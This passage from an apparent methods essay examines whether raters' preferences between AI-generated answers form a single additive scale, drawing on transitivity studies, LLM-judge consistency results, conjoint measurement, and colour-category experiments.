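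The nearest figure for how often an individual's preferences form cycles comes from a study of paintings. Kattner and Gast (2022), in *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, asked 145 people which they liked better in each of the 190 pairs that 20 abstract paintings form. On average, 39 of the 1,140 possible sets of three (3.4%) contained a cycle, compared with 25% if choices were random. Each person judged each pair only once, so some of these cycles must be slips. Comparisons of outputs might produce more cycles, because outputs have more attributes that a rater could switch between. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using cycles to measure how careful annotators are, but warns that this works less well for judgments of overall quality, where a cycle may only mean that the annotator changed criteria.

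Neither a low rate of cycles nor an ordinary significance test that finds no violation proves that preferences are transitive. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead assumes that there is a cycle unless the data rule it out. With three outputs and 100 independent judgments of each pair, majorities of 60% in a consistent order just miss significance at the 5% level, and majorities of 65% pass easily. Passing would establish only the order of the outputs. The rater in the opening example would pass even though the sizes of that rater's preferences are not additive.

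Researchers have far more data on language models that act as judges, but those results aren't evidence about people. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports that four models comparing summaries violated transitivity at average rates of 0.8% to 4.1%, and that the violations were concentrated in a few documents. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, found rates of 4.7%, 12.2% and 15.3% on long answers to questions. Some of these violations have causes that people may not share. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that violations are strongly correlated with how much a judge's verdict changes when the two outputs swap places. The effect of order can't be the whole explanation, because Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, still found inconsistencies beyond noise after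 fixing the order and the wording. For many of the models and tasks they studied, a mixture of several consistent orderings predicted the choices better than a single one.

### Varying two attributes independently

Psychophysicists use conjoint measurement to study stimuli that differ in two respects. Knoblauch and Maloney, in *Estimating Perceptual Scales with Interval Properties*, trace the method to a 1964 paper by Luce and Tukey and describe a version that allows for noise in the observer's judgments, which Ho, Landy and Maloney published in 2008. In that version, computer-generated surfaces vary in bumpiness and gloss, and every level of bumpiness occurs with every level of gloss. An observer sees two surfaces in turn and says which is bumpier.

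The additive model gives a surface with bumpiness b and gloss g the perceived bumpiness ψ(b) + χ(g). The observer picks surface 1 when

Δ = [ψ(b₁) + χ(g₁)] − [ψ(b₂) + χ(g₂)] + ε

is above zero. If gloss had no effect on perceived bumpiness, χ would be the same at every level. With the lowest level of each attribute set to 0 and the noise to 1, five levels of each attribute leave 5 + 5 − 2 = 8 values to estimate from the choices.

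Trade-offs determine the spacing between levels on each scale. Suppose a rater finds that improving the style from fair to good exactly makes up for one extra factual error, whether the number of errors rises from zero to one or from one to two. Then the first and second errors lower the output's value to the rater by the same amount, because each offsets the same improvement in style. As in MLDS, choosing each output 50% of the time identifies such a trade-off, however noisy the rater's judgments are.

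But some attributes may not trade off at all. If no improvement in style can make up for a dangerous drug dose, raters will always choose the safe answer, and their choices will show only that the dose matters more than any difference in style.

Researchers test the additive model by comparing its fit with that of less restrictive models. For example, a study that combines three levels of accuracy with three of style has nine outputs and 36 pairs.

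| Model | Assumption | Values to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Each output's value is an accuracy part plus a style part | 4 |
| With interactions | Each output has a value of its own | 8 |
| Unrestricted | Each pair has a choice rate of its own | 36 |

Fitting a less restrictive model always raises the likelihood. If the simpler model is true, twice the increase in log-likelihood should be below about 9.5 in 95% of studies when comparing the first two models, and below about 41 when comparing the last two.

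Only the comparison with the unrestricted model tests whether a single scale exists. If good style adds more to a correct answer than to a wrong one, style and correctness interact, but every output can still have one scale value. In the opening example, adding interactions would not improve the fit because the closest scale was already additive, so a researcher who tested only for interactions would wrongly conclude that this rater fits the model.

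Whether two attributes interact can also depend on the choice of scale. Suppose correctness and clarity each double the value of an answer. An unclear wrong answer then has a value of 1, a clear wrong answer 2, an unclear correct answer 2, and a clear correct answer 4, so clarity adds 1 to a wrong answer but 2 to a correct one. On a logarithmic scale, it adds the same amount to both. Both scales put the answers in the same order, so choices can distinguish the two descriptions only through an assumption about the noise. Judgments of how large the differences are would test this more directly.

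### Changing one attribute of a text

An experimenter can change a surface's gloss without changing its bumps. Similarly, a writer or a language model could produce versions of one answer with zero, one or two factual errors, each in a plain, a fair and a polished style. Pairs in which the more accurate version has the less polished style would be especially useful, because people usually all choose the same version when two differ in only one respect.

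Edits rarely change only one aspect of an output. A more complete or friendlier answer is usually longer, and one with more caveats may be more accurate but sound less confident. Correcting a drug dose improves both accuracy and safety, so no set of edits to that sentence can separate their effects on people's preferences. An inserted error may also contradict the next paragraph and make the answer less coherent.

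Even an edit that changes only one attribute can change how raters perceive the others. For example, polished prose may make a false claim look more credible. Conjoint measurement can detect this if the experimenter asks "Which answer is more accurate?" instead of "Which is better?". The value of χ for style then measures how much style affects judged accuracy, just as the value for gloss measures how much gloss affects perceived bumpiness. Researchers could run this check before using the same texts to measure quality.

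### From correct to wrong

Categories may also keep gaps from adding up. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* reports an experiment in which seven people judged triads of colors taken from 32 hues around a circle. The researchers fitted separate scales for small and large differences. Sensitivity peaked at four of the six boundaries between named colors, such as green and blue, and the peaks were more pronounced for large differences. Judgments of large differences were also about three times as noisy, whereas MLDS assumes the same noise for differences of every size.

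The evidence that the effect grows with the size of the difference is suggestive at best. In a direct comparison of the two scales, sensitivity differed significantly at only two of 31 hue angles.

The step from a correct answer to a wrong one might behave like the step from green to blue, but this is only an analogy. People don't have to see two greens as more alike than they are, whereas a wrong answer may really be worth much less than a correct one. A single scale could still represent a large drop at the boundary as one large gap. The gaps would fail to add up only if raters gave the boundary more weight when comparing distant outputs than when comparing close ones. Researchers could test this by applying the color study's design to a series of answers to a numerical question, running from exact through slightly off to absurd.

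In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, users' choices depended on accuracy, judged on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of the value of accuracy was at the bottom of the scale, so moving from poor to middling accuracy mattered more than moving from good to perfect. The little that is known about accuracy therefore doesn't suggest a sudden drop in value at the first error.

### The case for a single scale

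Raters who pick one of two answers combine accuracy, tone and everything else into an overall judgment, and these judgments can be fairly consistent. Kattner and Gast used paintings by four artists with different styles, yet the pooled choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. People's direct ratings also rose linearly with the scale value Ψ, the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry strength, so the ratings and choices gave similar spacing between the paintings. When Kattner and Gast repeated the experiment with faces, a single scale no longer fit, and they had to add the gender of the face as a separate attribute.

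Simple additive models predict choices between outputs reasonably well. Jahan and colleagues scored answers on nine attributes, such as coherence, completeness and factuality. A weighted sum of the differences in these scores predicted human choices about as well as leading language models did. Xing estimates that using one score per model for the Chatbot Arena votes loses only about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, after allowing for noise, which is probably acceptable to a developer who wants a ranking.

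Predicting choices well is weaker evidence for adding up gaps. The closest scale in the opening example predicts all of the rater's choices correctly but still gets the value of style wrong by half. A decisive test has to compare gaps, which the four answers in that example make possible. Raters would give graded comparisons of "correct, clear" with "wrong, clumsy" and of "correct, clumsy" with "wrong, clear". They would judge the two pairs on separate occasions, mixed in with other pairs, so that they can't work out the expected answer. A rater with a single scale, on which accuracy is worth 10 and style 4, has gaps of 14 and 6. A rater who ignores style whenever accuracy differs has gaps of 10 and 10. If the difference between two such judgments has noise with a standard deviation of 4, the first rater will report a larger gap for the "correct, clear" pair about 98% of the time, and the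 second about half the time. Ten sets of answers would usually be enough to tell the two raters apart, if the grading categories are fine enough to separate the gaps.
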